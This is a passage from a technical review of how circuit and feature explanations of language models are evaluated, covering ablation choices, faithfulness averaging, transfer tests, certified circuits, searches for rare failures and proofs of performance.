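The last two choices can lead similar tests to give the same circuit different scores. One test runs the original prompt and ablates everything outside the circuit, so information about the repeated name can reach the output only through the circuit. Another runs the counterfactual prompt and restores the circuit's original activations, which components outside the circuit can then read and use to help produce the answer. A circuit that depends on this help could score well on the second test and badly on the first.

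Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit and two other published circuits in several of these ways and found that seemingly minor changes often changed the scores significantly. The original IOI study, for example, had described its circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components. Miller and colleagues concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. Seth and colleagues cite this work and add that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

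*Circuit Condensation* (2026) used counterfactual activations for its main tests. Under mean ablation, its circuits for completing Python docstrings had an accuracy of 0.00 in two models, while one circuit in a third model reached 0.92. The paper reports that sensitivity to the ablation method seems to increase with the share of connections ablated. This makes sense because a smaller circuit leaves more of the network running on replacement activations. Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but the scores of small circuits may also depend more on R.

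*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the effect of keeping extra connections. If a circuit includes one connection from an attention head to a later component, a strict test keeps only that connection, while a common, looser test keeps every connection leaving the head. On a sequence-copying task, the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The circuit tested this way can also be much larger than the one described. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, keeping all outgoing connections expanded one artificial model's circuit from 30 connections to 587.

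Some findings are more robust to the choice of replacement activations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* looked for backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over part of the IOI task when other heads are ablated. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them one at a time gave an AUC between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement activations. The paper's method, which accounts for heads that compensate for one another, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four kinds of replacement. These figures measure how well a method finds heads, not how faithful a circuit is, but they show that a result about a circuit can hold across ablations. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its sets of heads fixed and measures how much their reported effect depends on the replacement distribution.

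A low score with a second ablation limits what can be claimed about a circuit, but it does not prove the circuit wrong, because the second ablation may require it to do more. A circuit that scores well only with the "Alice" counterfactual may be sufficient to identify the repeated name when the rest of the network already carries both names and the form of the sentence. That is useful to know, but it does not show that the circuit can perform the whole task alone.

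### Averaging over prompts

A published score usually covers hundreds of prompts. Let gₙ be the full network's gain over the empty circuit on prompt n, and cₙ the circuit's gain. Wu and colleagues discuss two ways to combine N prompts:

average of ratios = (1/N) Σ cₙ/gₙ

ratio of sums = Σ cₙ / Σ gₙ

Three invented prompts show how these can differ:

| Prompt | Network's gain | Circuit's gain | Ratio |
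|---|---|---|---|
| A: John gives Mary an apple at the store | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| B: John speaks to Mary after an argument | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| C: a sentence on which the network barely prefers "Mary" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.00 |

The average of the ratios is 1.00, a perfect score, even though the circuit contributes nothing on prompt B. The ratio on C offsets the failure on B, although the circuit differs from the network by only 0.2 on C. The ratio of the sums is 4.4/6.2, or 0.71, which at least suggests a problem.

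Wu and colleagues average |1 − f| over prompts instead of f, which prevents this cancellation. In the example, the average unfaithfulness is 0.67. However, this average counts B and C equally, even though the circuit misses by ten times as much on B.

Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of sums, partly because most automated methods for finding circuits also sum or average effects over prompts. They also argue that extreme ratios are weak evidence of a circuit's quality. In one experiment, they looked for circuits that help GPT-2 Small choose a plural verb after phrases like "The dogs from the parks". They found a separate circuit for each prompt, so each circuit had to fit only one prompt. Unfaithfulness was low for most prompts but was about 20 for one. For that prompt, it was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections but about 80 with a larger one.

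The worst ratios tended to occur on prompts where the full network's gain was close to zero. The absolute difference between the network and the circuit tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the extreme ratios came largely from dividing by a small gain. Similar patterns appeared in IOI and in a year-comparison task, although many of the individual correlations were not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues therefore call the variation largely benign.

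Their explanation leaves some room for doubt. When a prompt has a weaker effect on the network, the contributions of the most important connections shrink the most. Connections outside the circuit then make up a larger share of the remaining effect, so the circuit really does explain a smaller part of it. This matters to a researcher studying why the network gives uncertain answers, though it hardly matters to one studying what produces the confident ones.

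The ratio of sums can also hide failures, because it is an average of the ratios weighted by the network's gain. Prompt A has 65% of the weight in the example and C only 3%. If the circuit's gain on A were 5.8 instead of 4.0, the total would be 6.2 and the ratio of sums would be 1.00, despite the complete failure on B. One remedy is to add up the absolute differences before dividing:

Σ |cₙ − gₙ| / Σ gₙ

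This is 0.35 for the table and 0.65 when the circuit overshoots on A, where 0 is a perfect match. It gives little weight to the small difference on C, and an overshoot cannot cancel the failure on B. It doesn't show which prompts failed, so researchers should publish the individual gains or at least the averages for each template. A failure like the one on B may affect a whole template, since Wu and colleagues found that models use different circuits for different templates.

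### When the score favours the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. In October 2026, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested whether, when two circuits are the same size, the one with the higher faithfulness score also reproduces more of the network's behaviour on new prompts.

The faithfulness score in the main experiments uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to compare the full probability distributions over answers. The researchers computed it on 100 prompts. As a second measure, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full network on another 100 prompts, even when that answer was wrong. For a task in which the model completes a year range, they instead counted how often the second year was later than the first. The second measure always used resample ablation, with three donor prompts for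 each test prompt. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the second measure.

In the first experiment, the researchers edited known circuits rather than searching for circuits. They replaced between one component and 75% of the components with others from the network, keeping the size fixed. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two of these edited circuits. The figure in brackets is the average number of percentage points of behaviour a researcher would lose by choosing the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair.

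| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Year comparison | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring completion | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Choosing at random would misrank half of the pairs that are not tied. On the year comparison task, a score based on zero ablation does no better than that. Ten small artificial models with known circuits also had misranked pairs, sometimes with losses above 50 points.

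The researchers then compared circuits that four automated methods had found for the same four tasks. With resample ablation, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, but the average loss was at most two points. Using the logit difference instead of KL divergence gave a similar overall rate, 16.4% compared with 18.0%. This result is also relevant to f, because f ranks circuits in the same order as m(C) when the prompts and ablation are fixed and the denominator is positive. Ranking by f therefore also has the drawback of favouring circuits that overshoot.

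Chance may account for many of the small losses. In the first experiment, half of the misrankings with resample ablation involved a loss of one point or less, or one prompt in 100. If two circuits differ on five of the 100 prompts, the difference between their results has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the results with zero ablation, where the median loss was 14 points.

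The comparison between ablations also depends on how the study defines the better circuit. The second measure uses resample ablation, which favors a faithfulness score that uses the same ablation over one that uses mean or zero ablation. A researcher who thought mean ablation was the right standard could read the disagreement as evidence against resampling. The two measures also measure different things, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer and a larger one can leave it unchanged. The study acknowledges this, and that a circuit can reproduce the network's answers without using the same mechanism.

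To find out why the rankings went wrong, the researchers selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored the normal activations of some excluded connections, leaving both circuits unchanged. In 96 pairs, this made the score favour the better circuit on both sets. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough. The replacement activations therefore contributed to the errors, even when they came from real prompts. However, the search for connections to restore allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and the restored activations may provide information that the circuit could not compute itself. The researchers therefore propose the procedure only as a diagnostic, not as a new score.

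A small lead in faithfulness is weak evidence that one circuit is better than another, especially if the lead disappears with other donor prompts. Checking the circuits' answers on new prompts helps, but those prompts may be very similar to the old ones. In this study, all the IOI prompts had the two names in the same order.

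## Scoring a circuit on prompts it was not found on

Researchers often name a circuit after a whole task, even though they found and scored it on prompts built from a few templates. A transfer test checks whether the circuit also accounts for the network's behaviour on other prompts for the same task. If it doesn't, the network may process those prompts differently, or the circuit may have been incomplete from the start.

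### How the test works

Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the network reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to complete "Box D contains the". The test has five steps:

1. Write variants of the prompts that keep the task but change the syntax (such as the order of the names), the complexity (such as the number of boxes) or the domain (such as "Person X" instead of a name). The study has 32 variants.
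2. Find a circuit on each variant, using the same method and circuit size throughout. Here each circuit came from 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of the network's connections.
3. Score each circuit on new prompts from every variant it is to be compared with, here 200 per variant.
4. Compare each score with that of the native circuit, meaning the one found on the variant being tested.
5. Count a failure only if the circuit falls short of the native one by more than the noise floor.

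If Cᵢ is the circuit found on variant i, and Dⱼ is the test set for variant j, the shortfall is

Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ; Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ; Dⱼ),

where f is faithfulness. The native circuit is the benchmark because some variants are harder to fit than others. In GPT-2, the circuit for ordinary two-person IOI prompts scores 0.73 on its own variant and 0.42 on prompts with three people. However, the native three-person circuit scores only 0.56, so the shortfall is 0.14 rather than 0.31.

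To estimate the noise floor, Rai and colleagues drew two bootstrap samples from a variant's test set, scored the native circuit on both, and recorded the absolute difference between the scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. A transfer fails if Δ exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. If the scores are roughly normal with standard error σ, the floor is about 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.8σ. The median floor was 0.056, which implies a standard error of about 0.02.

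This floor covers chance variation in the test prompts but not in the search for the circuit. When Rai and colleagues found circuits on two separate halves of the same variant's prompts, the circuits shared only about 73% of their connections. A second set of discovery prompts could therefore give a native circuit with a different score. Finding several circuits per variant and scoring each one on new prompts from its own variant would give a more complete floor.

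The researcher also has to decide which prompts belong to the same task. The study's passive variant reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given drink by", with "Mary" as the answer. The rule of choosing the name that occurs once still works, but the answer is now the giver instead of the indirect object. Another variant adds the sentence "Mary was talking on the phone", so both names occur twice and the rule gives no answer.

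### Results for 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues compared only variants that differ in one respect. They also left out tasks that a model performed poorly and one pair whose noise floor was too high for any shortfall to count. The remaining 136 pairs had these outcomes:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
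| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of 272 transfers, counting each direction separately, 100 failed. If every circuit were as good as the native one, chance would produce about seven failures, so noise in the test prompts cannot explain most of the 100. The totals mainly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. These pairs are not independent, because 28 of them in each model come from the same eight circuits, so one poor circuit affects seven pairs.

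Each of those eight circuits comes from prompts that list eight objects and ask about a different one of the eight positions. In Qwen, the circuit for the first position scores 0.80 on its own prompts and between 0.68 and 0.89 on prompts about the second to seventh positions, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The native circuit for the eighth position scores 0.93 on those prompts, which is 0.66 higher. The paper's main text describes this gap as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but its full results show that the two scores belong to different circuits.

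A one-way transfer is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. Another possibility is that one circuit is better than the other. In GPT-2, the circuit for IOI prompts that name the subject first scores 0.85 on both that variant and the passive variant. The passive circuit is weaker on both, scoring 0.72 on subject-first prompts and 0.52 on passive ones, but the result still counts as a one-way transfer.

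The test also doesn't penalize overshooting, because Δ is positive only when the borrowed circuit scores lower than the native one. In Qwen, the entity-binding circuit for eight boxes scores 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, where the native circuit scores 1.11. This passes as a successful transfer, although the borrowed circuit's gain over the empty circuit is nearly twice the full network's. The two-box circuit fails on prompts with eight boxes, where it scores 0.68 and the native circuit scores 1.06. Under a test based on distance from 1, this pair would therefore fail in both directions.

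Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs that failed in both directions to be their strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. The table gives each borrowed circuit's score, with the native circuit's score in brackets.

| Variants | Model | First circuit on second variant | Second circuit on first variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI: names, letters | GPT-2 | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
| IOI: names, letters | Llama | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
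| IOI: names, letters | Qwen | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |
| IOI: three people, added sentence | Llama | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
| Binding: first position, eighth | Llama | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |
| Binding: third position, eighth | Qwen | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Binding: fourth position, eighth | Qwen | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |

Some of these failures are slight. In the sixth row, the borrowed circuit's 0.96 counts as a failure even though it is closer to 1 than the native circuit's 1.08. Transfer between names and letters fails more consistently, in both directions in all three models. However, the letter prompts also end differently, in "gave a drink to Person", so the network has to predict the answer from a different final word.

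### One circuit for two tasks

A researcher whose circuit fails on a new variant might add that variant's prompts to the discovery set and search again. The new circuit may score well on both variants, but this doesn't show that the network uses one mechanism for both.

Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing tasks that clearly require different circuits. They found circuits in Llama on 600 addition prompts, on 600 entity-binding prompts, and on a mixture with 300 of each. All three circuits had the same number of connections.

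| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails completely or almost completely on the other's task, while the mixed circuit scores at least as high on each task as the circuit for that task. The average score across the two tasks rises from 0.38 for the addition circuit to 0.81 for the mixed one. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

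This happens because the search ranks connections by their average effect. Suppose one connection has an effect of 10 on addition and none on entity binding, while another has an effect of 3 on both. In an even mixture, their averages are 5 and 3, so the connection used only for addition ranks higher. The ranking gives no extra weight to connections that both tasks share. The mixed circuit can stay small because the least important connections in each single-task circuit contribute little to that circuit's score.

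The mixture does not have to be even. In GPT-2, a mixed circuit for IOI and sequence completion reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score when 30% of the prompts were IOI prompts, and matched it at 40%. The result depends somewhat on the search method. With a cruder estimate of each connection's effect, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that a search can merge mechanisms without this being visible in the score, not that this always happens.

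The researchers propose a method, DCD-Cluster, that estimates which connections matter for each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns, and finds a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, it mostly separated the two variants without labels showing which variant each prompt came from. In four of the seven, different groups' circuits clearly explained different variants. Random groups showed a boundary between variants in two of the seven. For the other pairs, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also specified the number of groups, which someone studying an unfamiliar task would not know.

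### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits found on two sets of prompts can also differ even when the network does the same computation on both. Suppose two connections carry the same information and the network needs only one of them. A search that removes unnecessary connections one at a time will remove whichever seems slightly less important and keep the other. A small change in the prompts could change which one it keeps.

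*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, after which the model should predict the target. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They searched for a circuit three times per model in each of four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, which gave 75 circuits.

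Circuits from different bands had different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. These differences are weak evidence that the network copies rare words by a different mechanism, because repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits. Connections found in only one band also helped on the others, which suggests a shared mechanism. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands and found them interchangeable.

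To check that their tests could have detected a difference if one existed, the researchers trained small networks on a task with two rules. One cue signalled that the network should copy a word from the prompt, and the other that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that different groups of components handled the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. For the copying task, the tests had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model. The study did not examine particular token positions or features within a component, so the network could still treat rare words differently there.

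These results conflict less with those of Rai and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Both studies found that circuits for repeated sequences transfer well. Rai and colleagues also found little relation between shared connections and transfer, except when neither circuit in a pair transferred. The typical pair shared about 70% of its connections when both circuits transferred, 71% when one did, and 62% when neither did. The disagreement is mainly about whether a failed transfer in entity binding or IOI shows a different mechanism.

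*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) gives another reason for caution about IOI. It tested the original GPT-2 circuit on two kinds of prompt that it should fail on if the published account of its algorithm is right. The circuit kept its high logit difference on both, and most of its attention heads behaved almost exactly as they did on ordinary prompts. Similarly, Rai and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit for ordinary prompts scores 0.61 on the variant in which both names occur twice, while the native circuit scores 0.56.

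The circuit's heads can work on a wider range of prompts than the explanation of what they do would predict. However, the full network performed worse on the two new kinds of prompt, and the circuit significantly outperformed it. Suppose the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0 and the circuit has 2.7 on both old and new prompts. If the network falls from 3.0 to 1.5, faithfulness rises from 0.9 to 1.8. The circuit still solves the task but no longer matches the network. The ablation could contribute to this mismatch, because the replacement activations may remove the extra information that lowers the network's performance, which would give the circuit an easier problem to solve.

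### Telling one mechanism from two

A failed transfer and a low overlap are each compatible with one mechanism or two. The methods used in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggest four further tests:

| Test | Expected with one mechanism | Expected with two |
|---|---|---|
| Find several circuits on each variant | Circuits from the same variant differ about as much as circuits from different variants | Circuits from different variants differ more |
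| Score only the connections that both variants' circuits share | They suffice for both variants | They are insufficient for at least one |
| Add the connections found on only one variant | They help on both variants or on neither | They help mainly on their own variant |
| Copy internal activations from a prompt of one variant into a run on the other | The output changes as a common algorithm predicts | The output does not change as predicted |

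For the last test, a researcher could take a letter prompt that repeats the first person and a name prompt that repeats the second. If a component encodes which position was repeated, copying its activation from the letter prompt into the run on the name prompt should switch the network's answer to the other name. This would be strong evidence that the component has the same function on both variants, even if the searches kept different connections around it.

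None of these tests is decisive alone. The shared connections form a smaller circuit, so they may score poorly just because too little of the network remains. Comparing them with equally small random subsets of the native circuit would help rule this out. Researchers should also repeat the transfer test at several circuit sizes, since a failure at 5% of connections may disappear at 10%, and any circuit transfers once it includes the whole network.

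The evidence for one mechanism is strongest for copying, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared repeated searches, shared connections and internal activations. Entity binding seems likely to involve two or more mechanisms. The fall to 0.27 is far larger than the noise in the test prompts, and Rai and colleagues cite earlier work that found three interacting mechanisms for the task. It is less clear whether the mechanism changes when letters replace names in IOI. The borrowed circuits fail consistently, but they still recover between 56% and 79% of the network's gain, and the study did not test whether the shared connections would suffice.

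### Explanations that outperform the network

An explanation can also do a task better than the network outside IOI. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on artificial languages of balanced brackets and on code completion. They simplified each network's internal representations, for example by reducing the number of dimensions, and compared the simplified version with the original. The simplified versions consistently matched the originals better on familiar kinds of input than on tests of generalisation. In some cases the original generalised and the simplified version failed, and in others the simplified version generalised better.

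Suppose a network's activations vary along two directions, with variances of 9.9 and 0.1 on the original inputs. A simplified version of the network that keeps only the first direction preserves 99% of the variation on those inputs. If both variances are 5 on new inputs, it discards half the variation. The discarded half may contain information the network needs, or it may contain whatever leads the network to make mistakes. In the second case, the simplified version will be more accurate than the network but a worse explanation of it.

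This matters for interpreting a method that aims to find circuits that transfer better. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, start with a set of examples and any method for finding circuits. They delete each example at random with probability p, find a circuit on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component stays in the final circuit only if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, after an allowance for sampling error. With high statistical confidence, changing up to

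r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

examples would not alter any of the method's definite decisions to include or exclude a component. Here the brackets mean rounding down, and a change is an addition, removal or replacement. For the main image experiments, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95, which gives 1.17, or one change.

Those experiments used ResNet-101, an image classifier, and 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 100 classes. Each circuit was a set of channels, or feature detectors, for one class. The table shows how often the network and the circuits gave the right class on the original photographs and on four other datasets, using the best circuit size for each.

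| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs selected to fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings, poses and weather | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-C, blurred photographs | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the ImageNet classes | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

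The certified circuits were also 15% to 52% smaller. Part of the benefit seems to come from removing channels that respond to things that appear alongside an object. For digital watches, the method dropped channels that mostly responded to hands and wrists. It also did better than a majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the strict threshold improves on averaging alone.

The gains were smaller in other settings. With another way of ranking channels, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 0.24 to 0.28, and in a vision transformer the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two points. Anani and colleagues also tested circuits in the language model GPT-2 on prompts with added distractions. The certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary ones or slightly more so, and had 2% to 80% fewer connections.

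These scores measure how often a circuit gives the right answer, which may not be the network's answer. On ImageNet-A, the network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so they must disagree on at least 87% of the images. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 1.00. Removing the channels that support other classes could bias a circuit toward its own class, so the test should also include images of other classes.

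The guarantee is also narrower than the transfer results because it covers one change to a set of 50 photographs, not a switch to a different dataset. If every crocodile photograph includes water, so will every photograph in a random subset, and the method may keep, with high confidence, channels that respond to water.

Similarly, if half the examples come from each of two tasks, a subset of 20 will almost always include both, so the method may keep the connections for both mechanisms. Deleting more examples could help. For some language tasks, Anani and colleagues deleted each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99, leaving one prompt on average. With an even mix of two tasks, a connection used in only one of them would then appear in about half the runs at most, so the method would leave it out.

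## Searching for rare and worst-case failures

A label or circuit can score well on several datasets and still fail on inputs too rare to appear in any of them. Such rare failures barely change an average score. An explanation that scores 0 on one input in 10,000 and 1 on all the others averages 0.9999. A researcher therefore has to search for these inputs or prove a limit on how badly the explanation can fail on them.

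### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a researcher scores an explanation on n independent random inputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which for large n is

p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 draws without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.03%, or 30,000 failures in 100 million inputs. The chance that those draws include an input that occurs once in a million is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million draws.

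The bound also holds only for the distribution that the researcher sampled. Finding no failures in a sample of web pages puts no limit on the failure rate for source code or for prompts written to cause a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024) argue in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that rare events are worth studying partly because a change of distribution can make them much more common.

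Large samples are practical for circuits because a program can compare the circuit's output with the network's, but labels need a judge. At the detection prices quoted earlier, judging 3 million texts would cost about $180 per label. That is affordable for a few important labels, but the judge's mistakes would far outnumber the rare failures. If the judge is wrong about 1% of texts and the label fails on one in a million, a million texts will produce about one real failure and 10,000 false alarms. The researcher would have to recheck all of them with a more accurate judge.

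### Ranking prompts by the size of the error

The simplest search is to score many prompts separately and read the worst ones. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three published circuits: the IOI and year comparison circuits in GPT-2 Small, and a circuit for completing Python docstrings in a four-layer model. They measured the error on each pair of prompts as the KL divergence

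D_KL( M(x) ‖ C(x, x̃) ).

Here M(x) is the network's probability distribution over next tokens for test prompt x, and C(x, x̃) is the circuit's distribution under resample ablation with replacement prompt x̃. If the network is certain of its answer, a divergence of d means the circuit gives that answer a probability of e⁻ᵈ. This probability is about 0.55 for a divergence of 0.6 and about one in 1,100 for 7.

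For each task, they scored a million matched pairs and a million mixed pairs. The two prompts in a matched pair differed only as they had in the original datasets, so both prompts in an IOI pair named the same place and object. A mixed pair could combine any test prompt with any replacement prompt.

| Task | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
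| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 5.34 | 8.83 |
| IOI | Mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 12.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring completion | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 7.33 | 9.97 |
| Docstring completion | Mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 10.58 | 12.07 |
| Year comparison | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Year comparison | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 5.31 |

The matched IOI pairs are the clearest example of severe failures despite a low mean. The worst pair is about 15 standard deviations above that mean. In one of the worst pairs, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The network correctly predicts "Stephen" as the recipient, but the circuit predicts "Jacob", with nearly 700 times the probability of its next choice.

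Mixing pairs raises the mean divergence almost ninefold, so the IOI circuit does badly even on average, and no search is needed to notice the problem. The researchers defend mixing on the grounds that the place and the object have no role in the published account of the circuit, so changing them should not matter. Since it does matter, either the account leaves something out, or activations taken from an unrelated sentence disturb the network in a way that no real prompt would.

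Several of the worst IOI prompts involve a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit activate only in romantic contexts. This can't fully explain the failures, because four of the ten worst mixed pairs involve a basketball. Five of the ten also share one replacement prompt, so a few unusual prompts may dominate the list. For docstrings, seven of the ten worst mixed pairs share a replacement prompt with a parameter called "file", and the circuit predicts "file" in all seven. The search covered only eight objects, so it could not find failures involving others.

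The year comparison circuit did much better. On the ten worst mixed pairs, its most likely answer always matched the network's. The divergences on those pairs arise because a start year of 1694 leaves few possible end years in the same century, while a replacement year ending in 01 leaves almost all of them.

Ranking errors also gives a more detailed bound than counting failures. By the researchers' formula, 1,049 independent draws are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. The maximum is harder to bound. The million matched pairs were independent, so by the 3/n rule at most about three in a million such pairs have a divergence above the largest one found, but those few could be much worse. The mixed pairs give weaker evidence because they combine only 1,000 test prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts. A kind of test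 prompt that makes up 0.3% of the distribution has a 5% chance of being absent from all million pairs.

A researcher who suspects that an explanation fails on certain inputs can score those inputs separately. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the circuit chose the same answer as the network, separately for prompts the network answered correctly and prompts it answered incorrectly. If a network is wrong on 2% of prompts and the circuit reproduces none of its errors, overall agreement can still be 98%.

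### From a worst case to a failure rate

A search that favours bad inputs can show that failures exist, but it does not directly show how common they are. Importance sampling, described earlier for labels, can estimate how common they are. Wu and Hilton tested it on small language models by estimating the probability that a model's top prediction is a particular rare token. Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that produce the token and then reweighted them. Other methods fitted a distribution to the model's logits on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare outcome. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches did better than plain random sampling.

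*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem with a method that works on the model's internal activations instead of text. Its target probabilities range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. At one in a billion, random sampling would need about 3 billion inputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one example.

Neither study scores explanations, but a disagreement between a circuit and its network is also a yes-or-no event, so the same methods should apply. Suppose they disagree on one prompt in a million, and a guided search makes every failing prompt 100,000 times as likely. A thousand guided draws will then include about 100 failures, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵. The estimated rate is 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000, or one in a million. If the search never reaches some other kind of failure, the estimate will be too low, and the error won't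 be visible in the data.

### Changing one token

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) measured how much SAE features change when one token of the input changes. The researchers tested SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B on texts of about 5 to 30 tokens, including instructions and news titles. An optimisation procedure chose a replacement for each token in turn, or one extra token to add at the end, and the researchers averaged the results over these positions.

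For harmful instructions and an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, only about 20% to 30% of the most active features were still among the most active after the change. When the aim was to imitate the features of an unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap. The procedure could also switch more than 60% of the individual features selected for the test, and about 90% when the aim was to turn an active feature off. It consistently failed to turn on the features with the lowest activations, probably because many never activate on any input.

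In a separate case study, Li and colleagues chose features with clear, consistent labels on Neuronpedia and texts that strongly activated them. By changing the texts, they turned these features off too. If a changed text still fits the label, the label's precision on texts of this kind is lower than its usual score suggests. If a changed text turns a feature on without fitting its label, the label's recall falls.

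The study did not check whether each changed text still fitted the labels of the features that switched. It assumed that changing one token usually changes the meaning only slightly. That is often true, but adding "not" can reverse a review, and a feature for football should turn off when a short headline loses its only football word. Averaging over positions reduces this problem, since most positions do not hold the crucial word. Having a judge rescore the labels on the changed texts would show how many switches were errors in the labels.

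Li and colleagues checked whether the network still represented the general subject of the text. They trained simple probes on the network's own activations to detect one broad concept per dataset, such as whether an instruction was harmful. On 600 changed texts per probe, the rate at which the probe missed the concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that the network's representation stayed largely intact while the SAE's did not.

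This comparison favours the probes because the optimisation targeted the features. A search aimed at the probes might have made them fail too. The result still shows that a text's features can change a great deal while information about the text's subject remains in the network, so someone who reads only the feature labels could get the subject wrong.

### Proofs that cover every input

Unlike a search, which can reveal only the worst failure it found, a proof can cover inputs that nobody tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation into proofs about 151 very small transformers. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million), few enough to check them all.

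According to the explanation, the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. To turn this into a proof, the researchers replace ordinary ablation with "pessimal ablation". They assume the unexplained parts of the network take whatever values would do the most harm, rather than average or borrowed values. An input counts as correct only if the answer would still be right with those values. The share of inputs that pass is a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

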